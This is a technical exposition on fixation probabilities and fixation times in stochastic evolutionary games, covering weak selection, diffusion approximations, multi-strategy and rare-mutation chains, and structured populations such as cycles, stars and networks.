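Antal and Scheuring found how long a winning mutant takes to fix in a large population under the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff. The time grows like N² in a neutral game, but only like N ln N in a dominance or coordination game. Much of the time is spent near the two ends, where players with different strategies rarely meet. The coordination result is surprising because a mutant must first spread against selection and almost never succeeds, yet the few that do succeed fix quickly. For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of Nowak and colleagues, this implies that tit-for-tat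 takes over fast if it takes over at all.

Antal and Scheuring conjectured that, in a population of any size, a strategy that reaches fixation in a coordination game never takes longer to do so than a neutral one. They checked about 50,000 random payoff tables for each population size from 2 to 100 and found no exception, but gave no proof.

### What weak selection does to the times

*Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* gives the first effect of selection on both averages. Write the advantage of A as uj + v, and let H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). Under the Fermi rule,

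t_1 ≈ 2NH + wvN(N − 1 − H)

t^A_1 ≈ 2N(N − 1) − wuN(N − 1)(N² + N − 6)/18

The first of these times depends only on v, roughly the advantage of a rare mutant, and the second only on u, how much that advantage changes with each additional A-player. The same is true for the Moran process, with different coefficients.

It makes sense that v affects t_1, because most mutants disappear while still rare. The equal-times result explains why v doesn't appear in t^A_1. Swapping the strategies leaves u unchanged and changes v to −(uN + v). The winning time must stay the same under this swap, so it can't contain a first-order term in v.

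For the stag hunt with ten players, u = 0.5 and v = −2. At w = 0.2, the formulas give 32 and 128 rounds, compared with exact values of 38 and 139. The paper's numerical examples suggest that the approximation is good only up to about w = 1/N, which is 0.1 here.

In the last row of the table, the formula for t^A_1 gives 187 rounds for an A mutant that wins, longer than for a neutral one, even though A is ahead in every state. This can happen when A's lead shrinks as A spreads, which makes u negative. Neutral mutants that win have usually spread quickly at first, because slow starters tend to die out. A large early lead lets slow starters survive, and the small lead later on does little to speed them up. Stronger selection eventually reverses the effect, and the winning time in this game falls to 57 rounds as w grows without limit.

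### A walk that forgets where it started

In coexistence games the fixation probability hardly depends on the starting point, and the times explain why. In the Snowdrift game that Traulsen and colleagues analyzed in 2006, twenty players compare total payoffs, and cooperators are ahead by 18 − 2j. The two strategies break even at nine cooperators. The exact sum gives these probabilities that cooperation takes over:

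| Cooperators at the start | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.142 | 0.155 | 0.179 | 0.492 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.161 |

The values plateau between five and fifteen cooperators, at about 15 percent for the weaker selection and about 2 percent for the stronger. A population that starts with either five or fifteen cooperators tends to move toward about nine, then wanders near that equilibrium for so long that the starting point no longer matters. Only a population that starts close to either end has a good chance of reaching fixation before it reaches the equilibrium.

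The height of the plateau depends on whether all cooperators or all defectors is the harder state to reach. Starting from nine cooperators, the walk has to move against payoff advantages that total 72 to reach zero and 110 to reach twenty. The difference is 38, so the odds of ending with all cooperators rather than all defectors are roughly exp(−38β), which is 0.15 for the smaller β and 0.022 for the larger.

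Starting from ten cooperators, the population takes about 4,500 rounds to become uniform at β = 0.05 and about 83,000 at β = 0.1. Without selection it would take 535 rounds.

Assaf and Mobilia describe the long wait for fixation with a quasi-stationary distribution, which gives the probability of each mixed state once the population has settled but before either type has fixed. The shape of this distribution stays almost constant, while the probability that the population is still mixed shrinks like exp(−t/τ). Individual runs can therefore differ widely from the mean time τ. About one in ten ends before 0.11τ, and one in twenty lasts longer than 3τ. Once the population has settled, the expected remaining time is about τ, however long the mixture has already lasted.

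The time to fixation or extinction varies even more when the population starts with a single mutant. In the 100-player game at the start of this section, the mean is about 540,000 rounds, but hardly any run lasts close to that long. In seven runs out of ten the mutant type disappears early, and in the rest the two types coexist for 1.8 million rounds on average.

Zhou and Qian (2011), in *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, picture the population as moving on a landscape given by the potential φ divided by N. The population moves downhill quickly, roughly as the replicator equation predicts, and uphill only by a rare run of unlikely steps. In a coexistence game, both ends lie uphill from the equilibrium, so Zhou and Qian argue that the mixture is the more relevant description on any reasonable timescale. They cite models of plankton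 in which the coexistence that matters happens within a single season, long before any species dies out.

A plateau in the fixation probability can reveal such a mixture, but its absence doesn't rule one out. Chalub and Souza treat a plateau strictly between 0 and 1 as a sign that the population's starting composition no longer matters. They call an equilibrium "essentially metastable" if its plateau persists as the population grows. An equilibrium at 0.4 fails this test, in line with their near one-half law, because its plateau sinks towards zero even though the mixture lasts longer and longer. They say that they do not study the timing of the process, and the word "metastable" can mislead a reader who misses that.

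### Exponential waiting

For the Fermi rule, Assaf and Mobilia found that the waiting times for the two exits grow like

all B: √N × exp(wN(b − d)² / (2(c − a + b − d)))

all A: √N × exp(wN(c − a)² / (2(c − a + b − d)))

In the game where A is ahead by 2 − 5x, b − d = 2 and c − a = 3, so the exponents are 0.4Nw and 0.9Nw. These are the heights of the two sides of the valley. For 100 players at w = 0.2, they are 8 and 18. The lower side determines how long the mixture lasts. The table gives the mean time to reach either end for a population that starts with 40 percent A-players.

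| N | w | Mean rounds | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 184 | 125 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.8 million | 13,400 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 7 billion | 54,000 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 1.7 billion | 13,400 |

With ten players, the mixture lasts only slightly longer than a neutral one. Doubling the population from 100 to 200 multiplies the time by about 4,000, and doubling w multiplies it by about 1,000. If each player reconsiders once a day on average, 1.8 million rounds among 100 players take almost 50 years, and 7 billion rounds among 200 players take about 95,000 years.

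Assaf and Mobilia's full formula, including the factors in front of the exponential, gives 1.55 million rounds for the second row, about 13 percent too low. The error shrinks as N grows. The method requires w to be much larger than 1/N, so it would not work for the first row.

Assaf and Mobilia call the two waiting times "conditional" fixation times, which can mislead, because each is the time one outcome would take if the other were impossible. With 100 players and w = 0.2, the all-A outcome would then take more than 20 billion rounds. But the rare runs that end all A take 1.8 million rounds on average, the same as runs that end all B, because a run that took much longer would almost certainly have ended all B first. Their equations imply this, since the probabilities of both outcomes approach their final values at the same rate, 1/τ.

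### Why diffusion misjudges rare crossings

The standard diffusion approximation replaces t_j by a smooth function and keeps only the mean and variance of each step. It works well for ordinary fluctuations around an equilibrium, but its estimate of the time until a population leaves that equilibrium can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

*Extinction times for birth-death processes* demonstrates this with a model of an infection in which n of N people are infected. Each infected person recovers at rate 1 and infects others at rate Λ(1 − n/N). If Λ is greater than 1, the infection settles near n = N(1 − 1/Λ) and persists until a rare fluctuation wipes it out. The paper reports that, for a population of 1,000, the diffusion estimate of the mean time to extinction is lower than the exact value by a factor of about 10⁷. The error depends heavily on Λ. The paper's formulas give a factor of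 about 56 for Λ = 2 and about 7 billion for Λ = 3.

Zhou and Qian use a simpler walk that shows where the error comes from. It starts at a reflecting wall, n steps above an absorbing state, and the odds of stepping each way are the same everywhere. When steps towards the absorbing state are more likely, the exact and diffusion times agree for large n. If steps away from it are twice as likely as steps towards it, each extra step of distance multiplies the exact time by about 2, but the diffusion time by exp(2/3), which is 1.948. This error of under 3 percent per step compounds, so the diffusion time is about 19 times too short for n = 100 and about 400 billion times too short for n = 1,000.

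In a game, the error comes from the gap between the diffusion's slope and ln γ, which also affects fixation probabilities, and it accumulates along the climb. In the coexistence game with 100 players, the diffusion lowers the exponent from 8 to 7.95 at w = 0.2, which hardly matters. At w = 1 it lowers the exponent from 40 to 34.7, making the estimated time about 200 times too short. *Extinction times for birth-death processes* finds that the N^(−1/3) limit applies here too, but to the drift. If w stays the same, the diffusion therefore becomes less reliable for estimating fixation times as the population grows, even though it is meant as an approximation for large populations.

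Assaf and Mobilia note that, for the Fermi rule, replacing the diffusion's slope with a straight line through the equilibrium happens to restore the exact logarithm, even though this is normally a further approximation. They think this coincidence explains why diffusion had worked so well for the Fermi process in earlier papers, but warn that it has no general implications.

### One diffusion for the short run, another for the long run

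An obvious remedy is to keep the diffusion's average motion and adjust its noise until the landscape is right. Hänggi and colleagues had proposed such a diffusion for chemical reactions, and Zhou and Qian applied it to the Moran process. Both versions have the drift T⁺ − T⁻. Their diffusion coefficients, before dividing by N, are

standard: (T⁺ + T⁻)/2

adjusted: (T⁺ − T⁻)/(ln T⁺ − ln T⁻)

The standard diffusion describes the motion correctly over any fixed stretch of time but gives the wrong long-run distribution. The adjusted diffusion gets the exponential part of the long-run distribution right but has too little noise away from the equilibrium, so its short-run motion is wrong. Zhou and Qian call this "diffusion's dilemma" and conclude that no single diffusion gets the short-run motion, the long-run distribution and the infinite-population limit all right.

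This matters more when selection is stronger. Under the Fermi rule, for a lone stag hunter among ten players, the adjusted coefficient is less than 1 percent below the standard one at w = 0.2, but 40 percent below it at w = 2.

In coordination games, using the wrong landscape can change which strategy appears to be favoured. Zhou and Qian study a large Moran population that has not yet reached an end. Its distribution is concentrated near the end with the lower potential. They found a game in which the two ends have equal potential in the exact landscape but not in the standard diffusion's. Games close to that one can favour one strategy in the original process and the other in the diffusion. This can't happen under the Fermi rule, because the diffusion changes the size of each slope equally for advantages and disadvantages of the same size, so both processes favour the risk-dominant strategy.

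*Extinction times for birth-death processes* tried a similar correction, choosing both the drift and the noise to reproduce the quasi-stationary distribution, including the factor in front of the exponential. The resulting extinction time had the right exponent but the wrong factor in front. The paper recommends the exact sum, or its large-population formula, unless the process can barely sustain a mixture.

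## When one number does not describe the population

The exact sum needs a single ratio γ_j for each number j of A-players. A model has such a ratio only if all populations with the same j have the same odds of gaining rather than losing an A-player. As before, j must also change by at most one in a round, and a lost strategy must not return.

Arrangements with the same number of mutants need only have the same odds of a gain against a loss; the probabilities themselves can differ. On a network where every player has the same number of neighbours and mutants have a constant fitness r, a gain is r times as likely as a loss across each link between a mutant and a non-mutant, so γ = 1/r however the mutants are arranged. As Díaz, Goldberg and colleagues (2011) note in *Approximating Fixation Probabilities in the Generalized Moran Process*, the process on such a network is equivalent to a biased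 walk on a line. The arrangement affects only how long fixation takes.

In other models, the state has to record more than j:

| Process | What the state records | Mixed states, ten players |
|---|---|---|
| Two strategies, everyone can meet | Number of A-players | 9 |
| Two strategies on a cycle, starting from one mutant | Number of A-players | 9 |
| Two strategies on a star | A-players at the edge, strategy at the centre | 18 |
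| Three strategies, everyone can meet | Numbers of A-players and B-players | 63 |
| Two strategies on an arbitrary network | Every player's strategy | up to 1,022 |

### Three strategies

With three strategies, a population can move to any of six neighbouring compositions, because each strategy can gain a player from either of the others. The equation for the fixation probability then contains six differences instead of two. One difference is no longer enough to find the next, as it was with two strategies, so the equations for all compositions have to be solved together.

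Once one of the three strategies has disappeared, the other two follow an ordinary two-strategy walk, and the exact sum gives their fixation probabilities. The unknowns are the probabilities from states in which all three are present. Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia (2026), in *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection*, give the number of such states as (N − 1)(N − 2)/2, which is 36 for ten players and 4,851 for a hundred. A computer can solve for that many unknowns, but each additional strategy multiplies their number.

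### Kolmogorov's loop condition

A potential would assign a height to every composition, so that the difference in height between two neighbours gives the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities of a step and its reverse. On a line, we can always find the heights by adding up these logarithms from one end. With three strategies, different routes lead to the same composition, so a potential exists only if they all give that composition the same height.

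Under Kolmogorov's criterion, this works when the product of the transition probabilities around every closed loop is the same in both directions. On a line, every loop retraces its steps, so the condition always holds.

Rock-paper-scissors violates this condition. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In a population of ten, three players play each strategy while the tenth switches from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each switch copies a strategy whose payoff is 0.1 higher, or 0.1 lower if the loop runs in reverse. The chances of meeting a player with the required strategy cancel around the loop, so under the Fermi rule the forward loop is e^(0.3w) times as likely as the reverse. This ratio is 1.06 at w = 0.2 and 1.82 at w = 2, and no assignment of heights can reproduce it.

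For the Moran process with exponential fitness, the condition holds in exactly those three-strategy games that have a potential in Monderer and Shapley's sense. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, call such games "an exception rather than a rule".

Even when a potential exists, it doesn't give the fixation probabilities by itself. In the electrical picture, the potential determines the resistances and the fixation probability is the voltage. In a single row of resistors, the same current flows through each one, so the voltages follow directly from the resistances. In a two-dimensional grid, the current divides among many routes, and finding how it divides requires solving the whole set of equations. For example, three types with constant fitnesses satisfy the loop condition, but Braga and colleagues still need an approximation for them.

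### Starting from the neutral answer

The colour argument for neutral mutants works for any number of types, so without selection each type i takes over with probability x_i, its initial share. Braga and colleagues calculate the first correction to this probability when selection is weak.

They replace the discrete Moran process with a diffusion and split the diffusion's equation into a neutral part and a small part due to selection. If fitness is a polynomial in the shares of the types, the correction due to selection is also a polynomial, and matching its coefficients gives a small set of linear equations. With M types and fitness of degree d in each share, there are at most (d + 2)^(M−1) coefficients for each type, whatever the population size. For three types with linear fitness, that is at most nine per type.

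When type i has constant fitness 1 + s_i, the result is

φ_i = x_i + (N x_i/2)(s_i − s̄)

Here φ_i is the fixation probability of type i, not a potential, and s̄ is the average of s over the initial population. Selection therefore favours a type if its fitness is above the initial average, and a type can benefit from a third, weaker competitor. For a population of 100 initially split equally among four types with s = 0.010, 0.005, −0.005 and −0.010, the formula gives fixation probabilities of 0.375, 0.3125, 0.1875 and 0.125.

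They also solve a coordination game in which type i has fitness 1 + s_i x_i, so each type does better when it is more common. Their result can be rearranged as

φ_1 = x_1 + (N x_1/6)[s_1(1 − x_1²) − s_2 x_2(1 + x_2) − s_3 x_3(1 + x_3)]

If type 1 is rare and the rest of the population is type 2, selection favours type 1 when s_1 > 2s_2, which is the one-third law. If the rest is split equally between types 2 and 3, with s_2 = s_3, the threshold drops to s_1 > 1.5s_2.

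Simulations of the discrete process, using 100,000 runs per point for constant fitness and a million for the coordination game, agreed closely with both formulas. The derivation requires the s_i to be below about 1/N, but the constant-fitness formula remained accurate for somewhat larger values.

The effects can be hard to measure. In a third example, types 1 and 2 increase each other's fitness. Braga and colleagues suggest isolating this effect by comparing populations that contain type 2 with populations that contain a neutral substitute. When the help is equally strong in both directions, type 2 raises type 1's chance of fixation if type 1 starts below half the population and lowers it otherwise. With 100 individuals, s = 0.01, and types 1 and 2 each starting at a quarter of the population, the difference is only 0.005. An experiment would need about 55,000 populations in each condition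 for that difference to be even twice its standard error.

### Rare mutations

Assuming that mutations are rare instead keeps the exact two-strategy results at any strength of selection. If they are so rare that each mutant takes over or disappears before the next one arises, at most two strategies are present together. The population moves between states in which everyone uses the same strategy, and the fixation probabilities determine how likely each move is. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) gives the Markov chain for d strategies. Each mutant is equally likely to use any of the d − 1 other strategies, so the chance that a mutation turns an all-U population into an all-V one is ρ_UV/(d − 1), where ρ_UV is the fixation probability of a lone V-player among U-players.

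As an example, we can add a thief to the stag hunt. A thief who meets a stag hunter makes off with the catch and earns 6, and the hunter gets nothing. Against anyone else, a thief earns 1. Hare hunters still always earn 2. Thieves are then always one unit ahead of stag hunters and one unit behind hare hunters, so the geometric series gives four of the six fixation probabilities. The other two are the familiar values for stag and hare. For ten players under the Fermi rule with w = 0.2:

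| Lone mutant | Among stag hunters | Among hare hunters | Among thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunter | – | 0.079 | 0.035 |
| Hare hunter | 0.032 | – | 0.210 |
| Thief | 0.210 | 0.035 | – |

In the long run, the population must enter each uniform state as often as it leaves it. Let S, H and T be the shares of time spent all stag, all hare and all thief. For stag hunting, the balance is

S(0.032 + 0.210) = 0.079H + 0.035T

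Together with a similar equation for hare hunting and S + H + T = 1, this gives 21 percent stag, 53 percent hare and 26 percent thief. Without thieves, the population would hunt stag 71 percent of the time and hare 29 percent. Adding thieves reverses the ranking because thieves replace stag hunters and hare hunters then replace the thieves. The fixation probabilities between stag and hare haven't changed. This chain also violates the loop condition, since the cycle from stag to thief to hare and back to stag is 90 times as likely as its reverse.

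*Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008) gives a simple rule for weak selection. One of n strategies has a share above 1/n if its average chance of taking over the other strategies exceeds their average chance of taking it over. This rule correctly puts hare above one third and stag below it. For thieves the two averages are exactly equal, so the rule predicts a share of one third. Their actual share is 26 percent because selection at w = 0.2 is too strong for the rule to be accurate.

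The chain's main advantage is that it has few states. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) studied players who choose among up to 256 strategies for a repeated game whose payoffs change with the players' behaviour. A population of 100 has about 10⁹⁰ possible compositions, but only 256 of them are uniform. The transitions between uniform populations also helped to explain why, surprisingly, players in one game cooperated less when they knew the current state of their environment. This knowledge made more strategies available, some so similar to the main cooperative strategy that they could replace it almost by neutral drift. Defectors could then occasionally invade. Researchers also use the method for small models, such as the one in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent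 returns* (2026), which has just two strategies, cooperation and defection.

### How rare is rare enough?

If a player who reconsiders mutates with a small probability μ, the population is mixed for a fraction of about μt_1 of the time, where t_1 is the average number of rounds before a lone mutant takes over or disappears. For ten neutral players t_1 is 57, so with μ = 0.001 the population is mixed about 5 percent of the time. In the coexistence game with 100 players and w = 0.2, t_1 is about 540,000. Keeping that population uniform 99 percent of the time would require fewer than one mutation in 50 million rounds.

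Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, proved how the required mutation rate depends on the population size N. They compared the true long-run distribution with the chain's prediction, measuring the error as half the sum of the absolute differences. For a fixed strength of selection w and a large population, a mutation rate of order ε/(N ln N) keeps the error below ε in every two-strategy game except coexistence games, where the rate has to shrink exponentially with N. If w falls in proportion to 1/N, a rate of order ε/(N ln N) is small enough for coexistence games too.

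Checking μt_1 is safer than treating this result as a specific cutoff, because the factor ε and the constant that the formula leaves out both matter. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) cites 1/(N ln N) as the rate below which the chain is valid, which is 0.0022 for 100 players. But with two neutral strategies, a population at that rate is mixed about 85 percent of the time.

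At higher mutation rates, researchers usually simulate every player instead of using the chain. The trust-game paper did this and found similar distributions of the most frequent strategy at all the mutation rates it examined. The chain may therefore correctly identify the most frequent strategy even when its assumptions fail, but only a simulation can confirm that.

### Cycles

So far, any player could copy any other. Now suppose ten players stand in a circle, and each plays against and copies only their two neighbors. If one player starts as a stag hunter, the stag hunters always form an unbroken arc, since a new one can appear only beside an existing one. The length of the arc is enough to describe the population, and it changes by at most one at a time.

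A lone stag hunter earns 0, which is 2 less than the hare hunters earn. When there are two or more stag hunters, those at the ends of the arc average 2.5 because each has one stag-hunting neighbour, and they earn 0.5 more than the hare hunters. The required meeting has probability 1/N in every mixed state, so it cancels as before. Under the Fermi rule with w = 0.2, γ_1 is 1.492 and all the other ratios are 0.905.

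The exact sum gives ρ_A = 0.097 and ρ_B = 0.065. When everyone can meet and nobody plays against themselves, they are 0.058 and 0.039. The circle helps a lone stag hunter because a single convert is enough for stag hunting to earn more than hare hunting. It also helps a lone hare hunter, because the stag hunters they face earn only 2.5 instead of nearly 5.

Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed updating in structured populations*, use the same argument to find exact formulas for versions of the Moran process on a cycle. The argument requires the mutants to start next to each other. If two stag hunters start on opposite sides of the cycle, they form two separate arcs, and their total number no longer determines the probability of fixation.

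### Stars

In a star, one player at the centre is linked to all the others, called leaves, who are linked only to the centre. The leaves are interchangeable, so the state consists of the number of leaves that hunt stag and the centre's strategy.

The problem remains solvable because few moves are possible. While the centre hunts stag, the next change either adds a stag-hunting leaf or turns the centre to hare. While it hunts hare, the next change either removes a stag-hunting leaf or turns the centre to stag. Let C_i be the chance that stag takes over when the centre and i leaves hunt stag, and E_i the chance when the centre hunts hare instead. Then

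C_i = α_i C_(i+1) + (1 − α_i) E_i

E_i = β_i C_i + (1 − β_i) E_(i−1)

where α_i and β_i are the probabilities that the next change adds a stag-hunting leaf or turns the centre to stag. The pair (C_i, E_(i−1)) therefore determines (C_(i+1), E_i), and Brewster and colleagues write each step as multiplication by a two-by-two matrix. Two numbers move along the row instead of one.

On a star of ten players, with average payoffs and the Fermi rule at w = 0.2, a single stag hunter takes over with probability 0.456 if it starts at the centre and 0.037 if it starts at a leaf. The neutral values are 0.5 and 0.056. The centre is far more influential than any leaf because the other nine players can copy only the centre.

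### A fair game on any network

On an irregular network, two arrangements with the same number of mutants can have quite different fixation probabilities, so the state may have to list the type at every site. With N sites there are up to 2^N states, which is more than a billion for N = 30. The fair-game argument can still give exact results in the neutral case if some sites are weighted more than others.

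Díaz and colleagues study the version of the Moran process in which an individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. For any set of mutants, they define a potential as the sum of 1/(number of neighbours) over the mutants' sites. Consider a link between a mutant at x and a non-mutant at y, with d_x and d_y neighbours, and let W be the total fitness of the population. The mutant spreads along the link with probability r/(W d_x), which adds 1/d_y to the potential. The non-mutant spreads the other way with probability 1/(W d_y), which removes 1/d_x. The expected change is

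(r − 1) / (W d_x d_y)

When r = 1 this is zero for every link, so the expected potential stays constant. The chance of fixation is then the initial potential divided by its value when everyone is a mutant. In a ten-player star, a neutral mutant takes over with probability 9/82 (about 0.110) if it starts at a leaf and 1/82 (about 0.012) if it starts at the centre.

Imitation reverses this advantage. If a random player looks at a random neighbour and decides whether to copy it, the fixation probability from each site in the fair game is proportional to that site's number of neighbours. On the star, this gives 9/18 for the centre and 1/18 for each leaf. The neutral probabilities are the same if a random individual dies and a neighbour's offspring replaces it. Under both rules, the average over all ten starting sites is 1/N.

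Brewster and colleagues mix the two rules. If each round is equally likely to begin with a birth or a death, the biases cancel, and the expected number of neutral mutants stays the same from round to round. A neutral mutant then has a fixation probability of exactly 1/N from any site on any network. *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process* (2025), by the same researchers, gives a five-site example showing that a mixture can give a mutant a higher chance of fixation than either rule alone: the probability is 6/31 when birth comes first, 1/6 when death comes first and 1/5 under the equal mixture.

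### Only a bound under selection

If r is greater than 1, the potential rises on average, and the neutral probability is a lower bound on the fixation probability. In the birth-first process on the ten-player star with r = 1.1, the bound for a mutant at a leaf is 0.110, while the exact value is 0.199.

The potential's rate of increase also limits how long the process lasts on average. Díaz and colleagues proved that, for r > 1, the mean time to fixation or extinction on any connected network with N sites is at most N⁴r/(r − 1) rounds. For ten sites and r = 1.1, this bound is 110,000 rounds, whereas the mean time when every site is linked to every other is about 28. In their simulations, the time on the slowest networks they found grew like N³ rather than N⁴.

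Such loose bounds are still useful because they guarantee that simulation is practical. A mutant with r ≥ 1 on a random site takes over with probability at least 1/N, and each run is short enough that the work needed for a given relative accuracy grows only polynomially with N. If r is below 1, takeovers may be exponentially rare, and the guarantee covers only estimates of the extinction probability.

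For any mixture of birth-first and death-first rounds, Brewster and colleagues prove that the fixation probability is at least 1/N² if r exceeds the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest numbers of neighbours. On a ten-player star, r would have to exceed 81, so the result is more useful for networks in which everyone has a similar number of neighbours.

Games are harder still because the potential may give neither an upper nor a lower bound. In a stag hunt, for example, it may rise when the stag hunters are close together and fall when they are scattered. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, instead approximate games with three strategies on random networks where everyone has k neighbours. They assume weak selection and use pair approximation, which estimates who is next to whom from the frequencies of neighbouring pairs.

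Their results extend ESS_N to a population with two types of mutant at once. The resident must be fitter than both, and each mutant type's fixation probability must be below its initial share. In their coordination game, when k is small, only the strategy that earns the most against itself meets these conditions. Their illustrations use ten mutants in populations of 11 to 200, so at the smallest size the "resident" strategy has only one player. The results for larger populations are closer to the usual idea of invasion by rare mutants.

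### Replacing a whole generation at once

The Wright–Fisher process has only one coordinate but fails the test because j can jump by more than one. Each member of the new generation independently uses strategy A with probability

ξ_j = jF_A / (jF_A + (N − j)F_B)

where F_A and F_B are the fitnesses. The next number of A-players therefore has a binomial distribution.

In the stag hunt with exponential fitness and w = 0.2, a lone stag hunter has ξ_1 = 0.076. After one generation there are no stag hunters with probability 0.45, one with probability 0.37, and two or more with probability 0.17. The equation for ρ_1 therefore involves ρ_2, ρ_3 and all the others, so we can no longer calculate each difference between neighbouring values from the previous difference.

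The fair-game argument works for jumps of any length, so the neutral answer is still j/N. If A is ahead in every state, its expected number rises each generation, and its fixation probability must be above j/N. Chumley, Aydogmus and colleagues (2017), in *Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model*, obtain much closer bounds when A dominates. They find two numbers θ and ρ between 0 and 1 such that the average of θ^j never falls from one generation to the next and the average of ρ^j never rises. The optional stopping theorem then gives

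(1 − ρ^j)/(1 − ρ^N) ≤ fixation probability ≤ (1 − θ^j)/(1 − θ^N)

Both sides have the same form as the exact answer for a constant advantage in a one-step walk, but the numbers can differ considerably. Suppose a mutant's fitness is always e^(0.2) times that of the others. In a very large population, the mutant takes over with probability 0.18 if one individual is replaced at a time, but 0.34 in the Wright–Fisher process, which replaces everyone at once. Replacing everyone at once produces about half as much random variation per generation, so chance is less likely to eliminate an advantageous mutant early.

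These bounds don't cover the stag hunt, because neither strategy is ahead in every state. For ten players, one can solve the nine equations directly. A population of a thousand gives 999 equations, each containing almost every unknown, but an ordinary computer can still solve them.
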